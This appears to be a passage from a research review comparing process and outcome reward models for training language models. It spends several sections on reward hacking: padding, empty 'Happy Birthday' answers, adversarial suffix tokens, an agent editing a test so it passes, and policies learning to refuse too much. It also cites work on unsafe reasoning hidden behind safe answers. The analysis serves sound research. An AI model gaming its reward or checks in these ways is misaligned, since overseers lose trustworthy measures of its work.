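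The researchers found that the selection of training examples for the process judge favoured short solutions. An example check for the outcome judge only needs the right final verdict, but one for the process judge must agree with every step label up to the first error. If agreement is 90 per cent per step, 73 per cent of checks on a three-step solution are kept, but only 12 per cent of those on a 20-step solution. In the multi-domain data, 28 per cent of the process judge's example checks were kept overall, compared with 51 per cent of the outcome judge's. In engineering, the process judge's figure was 13.5 per cent. The process judge therefore learned mostly from short solutions and then had to judge long ones. It tended to help less in subjects where this mismatch was larger, with a correlation of −0.625.

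The researchers tried to repair both problems. The table shows the percentage of right answers when choosing among 16 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Verifier | Original | With new step labels | With looser selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process classifier | 65.6 | 66.6 | not applicable |
| Written process judge | 64.3 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Written outcome judge | 70.0 | not applicable | not applicable |

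The new labels came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and replaced about 60 per cent of the old ones. Neither repair closed much of the gap to the written outcome judge, so most of it remains unexplained. Both causes could still matter, because Gemini's labels may contain errors too and the looser selection removed only about a third of the mismatch in length.

The written outcome judge is also the slowest verifier, at 0.0571 seconds per solution. The written process judge, which stops at the first error, took 0.0306 seconds, and each classifier took 0.0005. Lee and colleagues still recommend the process classifier for short solutions when the step labels are clean and speed matters.

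The paper lists three limits: it used only supervised training, adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the full models, and gave the verifiers no tools. A more important limit for helpfulness is that the questions had known right answers. The verifiers also only chose among finished solutions, so the study doesn't show whether step rewards would train a better policy.

### Process rewards for agents that analyse data

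An agent makes and corrects errors as part of its normal work. When it writes code to analyse a data file, for example, it may guess a column name, get an error message and try again. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found that general-purpose process reward models often treated such guesses as fatal errors, even in runs that ended with the right answer.

These models also missed errors that produced no error message. In one run, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around proposed roads on a deforestation map. The code ran, but the map it saved didn't show the zone, and the reward model marked the step as correct.

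Qiu and colleagues built a process reward model called DataPRM to deal with both problems. Before scoring a step, it can run its own code on the agent's files. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0 for a mistake the agent can't recover from, and 0.5 for one the agent can correct after seeing the error message. With the 0.5 score, the scoring no longer assumes that everything after the first error is wrong.

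They tested it on two sets of data-analysis tasks, DABStep and ScienceAgentBench. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when each method chose among 16 runs by a 235-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Parameters | DABStep | ScienceAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | none | 38.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72 billion | 29.1 | 20.5 |
| GenPRM | 32 billion | 34.2 | 20.5 |
| The agent's own model as judge | 235 billion | 39.8 | 24.4 |
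| DataPRM | 4 billion | 40.9 | 25.6 |

The general process models did worse than a simple vote, while DataPRM did slightly better than the vote. On ScienceAgentBench, which had only 78 tasks in this test, DataPRM led by two tasks. A version of DataPRM that could neither run code nor give the middle score reached 38.9 per cent on DABStep, so those features added about two points.

The researchers then used DataPRM to train an agent, which Lee and colleagues had not done with their verifiers. The reward for a run of $T$ steps gives equal weight to the outcome and the average step score:

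$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\, r_{\text{outcome}} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Suppose two four-step runs both end in a wrong answer. One has step scores of 1, 0.5, 1 and 0, and the other has four zeros. Outcome-only training gives both runs 0, while this formula gives the first about 0.31. The researchers trained with GRPO on groups of four runs. If all four fail, their identical outcome rewards provide no signal, but the step scores can still show which run came closest.

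A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 78.73 per cent of the tasks on DABench and 64.84 per cent on TableBench, two other tests of data analysis. It scored higher on both than the same model trained with outcome rewards alone. After about 200 updates, the outcome-only model's choices had become less varied and its reward had stopped rising. With step scores, both the reward and the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts kept rising.

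This is good evidence for judging steps, but not for rewarding them separately. The formula combines the step scores into one number for the run, and GRPO then gives all the run's tokens equal credit. The experiment also didn't test a judge that could run code but gave each run a single overall score. Such a judge could give partial credit to failed runs, so the gain may come from the extra information rather than from dividing the run into steps.

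### Step judgment learned from outcomes alone

A judge can also learn to evaluate steps without step labels to train on. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels every step, and then predicts whether the solution is correct. The reward depends only on that prediction. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the output, including the step labels, so if careful checking leads to more correct predictions, training reinforces it.

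The researchers used only about 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. In the table, the ProcessBench columns give F1 for finding the first error in a mathematical solution. The agent columns give the percentage of runs in which the judge found the first error. The last two columns give the percentage of right answers when the judge chose among eight mathematical solutions.

| Judge | ProcessBench, before | After | Agent runs, before | After | Choosing, before | After |
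|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 | 42.5 | 45.0 | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 | 43.7 | 49.1 | 72.8 | 73.3 |

The score of 85.2 is higher than that of every other trained process reward model in the paper, including a 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels (78.3). Uesato and colleagues saw a weaker version of this result with their outcome model in 2022.

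Most of the gain from training depended on the judge writing out its reasoning. When it had to output its labels directly, the same training raised its F1 by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

Much better error-finding made little difference to choosing solutions, though. The thinking model gained 25 points on ProcessBench but only half a point in the last columns. A verifier can evidently choose well without locating the exact error in a bad solution. Finding errors matters more for correcting a solution or assigning credit to its steps.

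The gains were also much smaller for agents. Fan and colleagues explain this with a bound on how much the judge's reasoning $Z$ must reveal about the true step labels $Y$. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $R$ what the model has worked out before it starts to reason, and $P_e$ its error rate on outcomes. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information about the steps, in bits. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge reasons, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of an event with probability $P_e$. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if someone revealed every step label.

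Suppose success and failure are equally likely before the judge reasons, so the first term is 1 bit, and the judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so the second is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, the step labels nearly determine the outcome, so the last term is close to 0. If it is exactly 0, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. But if an agent's step labels predict success correctly only 80 per cent of the time, the last term is 0.72 bits. The right side is then negative, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

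Agent runs often fail because the agent didn't do something it needed to, such as gather enough evidence, so a run can fail without any single step being wrong. Open-ended answers can also fail by omission, like the ibuprofen advice without its warning. A judge that learns to predict people's overall verdicts may therefore not learn much about individual sentences.

During training, a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept improving at predicting outcomes, but its step judgments peaked early and then got worse. It may have learned to recognize bad solutions without checking them properly.

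### The right preference for the wrong reason

Preference judgments come closer to measuring helpfulness than any of these tests, because the judge has to decide which of two responses serves the user better. Many current judges write a critique of both responses before they choose. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with those people had written for the same pairs in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, to check whether the judges' critiques supported their choices.

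Even when a model judge chose the response that people preferred, its critique was flawed in 26.1 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In one example, two responses explained the causes of the French Revolution. The judge rated both as accurate and picked the first for its structure, but the human critic said the second contained historical errors. On MATH problems, by contrast, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare.

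The paper's explanation is that a comparison has only two possible answers. If a judge finds the real difference in 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40, it gets about 80 right, and about 20 of those (25 per cent) are lucky guesses. Someone who guesses on 40 mathematics problems will get almost none right. MMLU-Pro, with its ten options, falls in between.

These percentages probably overstate the problem, because a judge can have a good reason that the human annotator didn't mention. They also depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the critiques, including its own. The researchers checked this kind of comparison on 49 examples they had labelled themselves, and it was right about nine times in ten.

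Flawed critiques would be a serious problem for turning preferences into local scores. A training method that used them to choose which sentence to penalize would often choose the wrong one, even when the judge had ranked the responses correctly.

Wang and colleagues then trained judges to give better reasons. A judge got no reward for a wrong choice, a reward of 1 for a right one, and a bonus if its main criticisms also matched the human critique. Because few datasets include human critiques, a second model learned to predict the bonus for the rest. This raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 61.6 to 63.4 per cent, averaged over seven sets of comparisons. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8, which doesn't match its seven scores.)

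The better judge also produced a better policy. The researchers trained the same model once with each judge, and four language models compared the two policies' responses on Arena-Hard. The policy trained with the new judge won 52.3 per cent of the comparisons and lost 39.4 per cent, and it wrote shorter responses. Both judges compared complete responses, so the improvement came from training the new judge on its reasons. DeepSeek's proof verifier improved in a similar way once a second model checked the faults it listed.

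### Direct evidence on helpfulness and harmlessness

A direct test would require training an outcome model and a process model on the same open-ended responses and having people rate the responses each model selects. Lee, Qiu, Fan, Wang and their colleagues did not do this in any of their experiments. *Does RLHF Scale?* included human preferences in its training data, but only with labels for whole responses, so its process model was in effect an outcome model on those tasks.

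Step labels for open-ended tasks are hard to obtain. *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that hand-written rules for scoring steps often need an objective reference answer, and a request for advice rarely has one. In *OpenPRM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by building process reward models for open-ended tasks from preference trees.

The closest work to a direct comparison on helpfulness is *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025), which tests reward models that score tokens, sentences and whole responses. The sentence model did best on average, and it was consistently better at choosing among responses to AlpacaEval's general requests. Policies trained on its separate sentence scores also beat policies trained on the same scores combined into one number. In one example, the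 sentence model rewarded two sentences with practical suggestions and penalized a third that only complained.

This result conflicts with the experiments of Yin and colleagues, in which scoring by sentence was no better overall than scoring the whole response. The models, data and training methods differed, so it's hard to tell which result is more typical. The sentence model learned from human preferences instead of from people's verdicts on each sentence, so the comparison supports using sentences as a unit for learning and rewards, but it doesn't show that people can judge helpfulness one sentence at a time.

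For harmlessness, the main question has been whether to judge a model's reasoning as well as its answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models distinguish safe from unsafe content better in their final answers than in the reasoning before them. Rewarding only safe answers can therefore leave unsafe reasoning in place. The paper's method uses a language model to judge both parts and combines the results into one reward for the whole output. Judging the reasoning gives a more complete assessment of the response if users can read it. If the reasoning is hidden, the case for judging it must depend on what it reveals about the model's later behavior.

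## How each unit of scoring can be gamed

A reward model can score the better of two responses higher for a bad reason, such as its length. This does limited harm when the model only ranks finished responses. But training makes high-scoring traits more common, so the policy may end up writing long responses that aren't good. Step scores contain such errors too, and the rule for combining the scores can add a new one.

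### Length and refusal

Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, studied how policies learn to write too much and refuse too much from whole-response scores. In one dataset, GPT-4 preferred the longer of two dialogue summaries 61 per cent of the time, although the summaries were supposed to be concise. The labels don't show whether a summary won for its length or its content, so a reward model can fit them better by giving some credit for length. Similarly, if refusals often beat harmful answers in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour refusals in general.

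The researchers compared an ordinary reward model with one that writes text instead of giving a number. The new model learns to turn a rejected response into the chosen one and to repeat a chosen response unchanged. To score a response, the method compares each token with what this model would write. Tokens get +1 until the first mismatch. From then on, mismatched tokens get −1 and matching ones get 0.

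The table shows the results of PPO with each kind of score. The length columns refer to the summaries, and the helpfulness columns refer to safety dialogues, which a separate reward model scored.

| Reward | Length, 2B model | Length, 7B model | Helpfulness, 2B model | Helpfulness, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 147 | 147 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Ordinary whole-response score | 162 | 164 | −9.6 | −12.2 |
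| Token rewards added into one score | 145 | 144 | −9.2 | −8.2 |
| Separate token rewards | 149 | 145 | −4.1 | −4.0 |

The new reward model fixed the length problem even when it gave a single score, so the problem came from what the ordinary model had learned, not from scoring whole responses. The unit of scoring did matter for refusal, because helpfulness stayed low until the policy received a separate reward for each token. Both versions give a response the same total reward, so the improvement must come from how training assigned credit to the tokens.

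Refusing more often didn't make the ordinary policy especially safe either. GPT-4 gave its 2B version a safety win rate of 59 per cent against the starting model, compared with 88 per cent for the version with separate token rewards.

### Words that sway the total

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested how reward models score one-token responses. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 or 256,000 per model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

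The scores depended on more than meaning. One small model gave "LOVE" 4.56, "love" 4.34 and "Love" 4.28. Across the ten models, common tokens scored higher than they should have, and rankings differed widely even between models from the same developer. With the original prompt, the models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and a negatively framed one reversed this.

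Some of the errors concern harmlessness. The same small model scored "blacks" at −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31. The paper finds that reward models systematically mark down references to certain identity groups, and suggests harmlessness training may be the cause. A reward model that has seen such words mostly in rejected, hateful responses could learn to penalize the words themselves. A policy could then raise its score by avoiding the subject, even when the user asks a reasonable question about it.

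Adding a few words to a long response can raise its score. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack* on flawed solutions to competition problems, using process reward models from Skywork. They used the score at the last step as the score for the whole solution, then searched for 100 tokens that would raise it when added to the end. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, the added tokens raised the average score on eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. These tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38.

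### Why a sum pays for padding

Suppose a process reward model gives +0.2 to an empty step, such as "Let us think about this carefully", and +0.5 to a sound one. Ten empty steps total 2.0, while three sound steps that solve the problem total 1.5. The model has ranked the steps correctly, but the sum rewards padding. If empty steps scored −0.2 instead, the sum would reward stopping early.

The table compares several rules. Its last column adds a different kind of error, in which the reward model gives a single empty sentence a perfect score. Only the three sound steps lead to a right answer.

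| Rule | Ten empty steps at 0.2 | Three sound steps at 0.5 | One empty step at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total change from a starting score of 0.2 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Sum, plus 1 for a right answer | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum, plus 1 for a right answer | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The minimum and the total change both remove the reward for padding, but they favour the single empty sentence. Adding a reward for the answer ranks the sound solution first under either the sum or the minimum. With the sum, though, thirteen empty steps would total 2.6 and rank first again.

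*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training. A model wrote three steps of planning and then six steps of working, several of them wrong. The planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, a total of 2.71, but the working lowered the total to 2.54. Training on these totals taught the model to leave out the working, so it planned without solving anything.

With summed step rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30 per cent, from 39.5 per cent before training.

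### Taking the minimum

Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to make a response worth only as much as its worst step. They multiply each step's score $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With $T$ set to 0.1, as in the main experiments, steps that score 0.9, −0.5 and 0.8 get rewards of almost exactly 0, −0.5 and 0. The first two steps share the blame for the −0.5 because the first led to the second. The third step gets neither credit nor blame.

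They trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The first model's reward was a check of the final answer, and the second's was the minimum of the step scores. The third's used the step scores for every problem and also a check of the final answer for a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Answers only | Steps only | Steps and a tenth of the answers |
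|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as answer checks, and the versions with step scores needed about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. (The paper gives the second model's steps-only average as 49.3, but its five scores average 48.3.) Combining the two did best for all three models. Most of the combination's lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 per cent, so the smaller gains on the other two models are probably more typical.

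These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show what happened later in training. When only steps were scored, reward hacking returned at training step 270, and the policy began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its scores for these openings couldn't reflect the fact that no solution followed.

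Tiwari and colleagues saw the same failure sooner. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, with the minimum score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as its only reward. Within 100 steps the reward reached a perfect 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. Every response had become "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

An earlier attack had failed against this reward model. Adding 100 tokens lowered its average score on the new solutions from 0.29 to 0.25. The solutions still contained the flawed steps, so the minimum step score stayed low, but a policy in training can leave those steps out.

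A badly chosen baseline can also favour responses with fewer steps. At first, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of other responses from the reward at every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total reward of 0.5, one in a single step and the other across five. After the subtraction, the first has 0.4 and the second has 0. The policy learned to put everything into one very long step, which left a step-by-step judge only one step to score. A baseline that didn't depend on the number of steps avoided this.

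### Changes in score and checked answers

Rewarding changes in a running score, or advantages, removes the reward for padding, as with reward shaping, though empty text can still earn a reward if it raises the score. The protection is stronger if the final score is a reliable check of the result, because errors in earlier scores then cancel. In the table's example, both empty responses would total −0.2 and the sound one +0.8.

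This remedy worked well in Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment but poorly when Hu and colleagues applied it to a reward model's prefix scores. In their survey of process reward models, Zheng and colleagues mention a 2024 method, PAV, that similarly rewards each reasoning step for its progress.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, checking answers against stored ones stopped the empty responses. A response such as "Happy Birthday" can't match the stored answer, even though it can get a perfect step score. Checking only a tenth of the problems kept training about as stable as checking all of them.

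Answer checks can also be gamed. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step rewards, training collapsed at step 365, only a few updates after long, repetitive responses with correct answers first appeared. The answer check accepted these responses, and the process reward model didn't catch them because its training data contained nothing similar. Giving them no reward hardly helped, since the policy learned forms of repetition that the repetition detector missed.

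### Surveys that disagree

Zheng and colleagues rate outcome reward models as the hardest to hack and process reward models as more vulnerable. As evidence, they cite figures of 71.7 for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions, which they present as a sign that step signals are less stable.

The figures are standard deviations of text length, in tokens, in PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels. They don't measure how much any reward varies, and nobody trained a policy to obtain them. The comparison is also odd, because a whole solution contains all its steps, so its length would normally vary more than the length of one step. The smaller figure may be for the average step length within each solution. Averages vary less than individual values, and averaging four independent steps would halve the standard deviation.

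*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the opposite rating in a table, calling outcome models "easier to hack" and process models "harder to hack", but offers no evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) similarly argues that process models can "avoid tampering incentives", meaning reasons to interfere with whatever produces the reward. It also says outcome models may accept a right answer reached through wrong reasoning. For example, an agent could pass a software test by editing the test. Scoring only the result would reward this, but a judge that checked each step could notice the edit.

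The disagreement is partly about terminology. Zheng and colleagues rate outcome models highly because they assume a comparison with the true answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts such checks in a separate category, rule-based rewards, which it also considers much harder to hack than learned ones. A reward model trained on people's preferences between whole responses makes no such comparison, and most questions about helpfulness have no true answer. The high rating for answer checks therefore doesn't apply to the whole-response scores that trained policies to write at length and refuse.

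### How rare errors become common

The usual tests of process reward models measure how well the models find errors or rank solutions. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that these tests don't show what happens when text is optimized to raise the score.

On ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. Tiwari and colleagues then trained a policy against the smaller Skywork model, using the last step's score as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4 per cent. On new problems, the trained policy averaged 0.64 and the original policy 0.25. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions cut their average to 0.47, so 43 per cent of the gain came from style. Accuracy was too low for better mathematics to explain most of the rest. The policy was small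 and the problems were very hard, so it had few correct solutions to learn from, which probably made the hacking worse.

The strength of the optimization matters as much as the accuracy of the score. Suppose one response in a thousand from the reference policy exploits an error and scores 1 higher than every other response. Such a response appears 1.6 per cent of the time among 16 samples and 63 per cent of the time among 1,000, and best-of-N selects it whenever it appears. Training can go further, because it changes how often the policy writes such responses. The best policy under a drift penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales. The exploit would make up 0.7 per cent of responses with $\beta$ at 0.5 and 96 per cent with $\beta$ at 0.1.

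The combining rule affects this calculation by changing the gap in scores. If padding can add 3 to a summed score instead of 1, the exploit's share at a $\beta$ of 0.5 rises from 0.7 to 29 per cent, and more padding would raise it further. Taking the minimum limits the gap, because a minimum can't exceed the highest score for a single step, but this only helps if the drift penalty is strong enough. Cheng and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.001, which was far too low to stop the policy from exploiting a perfect score for an empty answer.

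Very small units can also make training less stable, as happened with the token-level version of *S2T-RLHF* at high learning rates. According to the paper, a preference between two responses contains too little information to score every token, so scoring each one amplifies the reward model's mistakes.

A more accurate reward model reduces these problems but may not remove them. Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier work on whole-response scores in which larger reward models delayed the decline in true quality but did not prevent it. Zheng and colleagues add that a reward model trained on labels from a model similar to the policy may make the same mistakes as the policy and so reward them. They recommend updating the reward model during training so that it learns to penalize new exploits as they appear.
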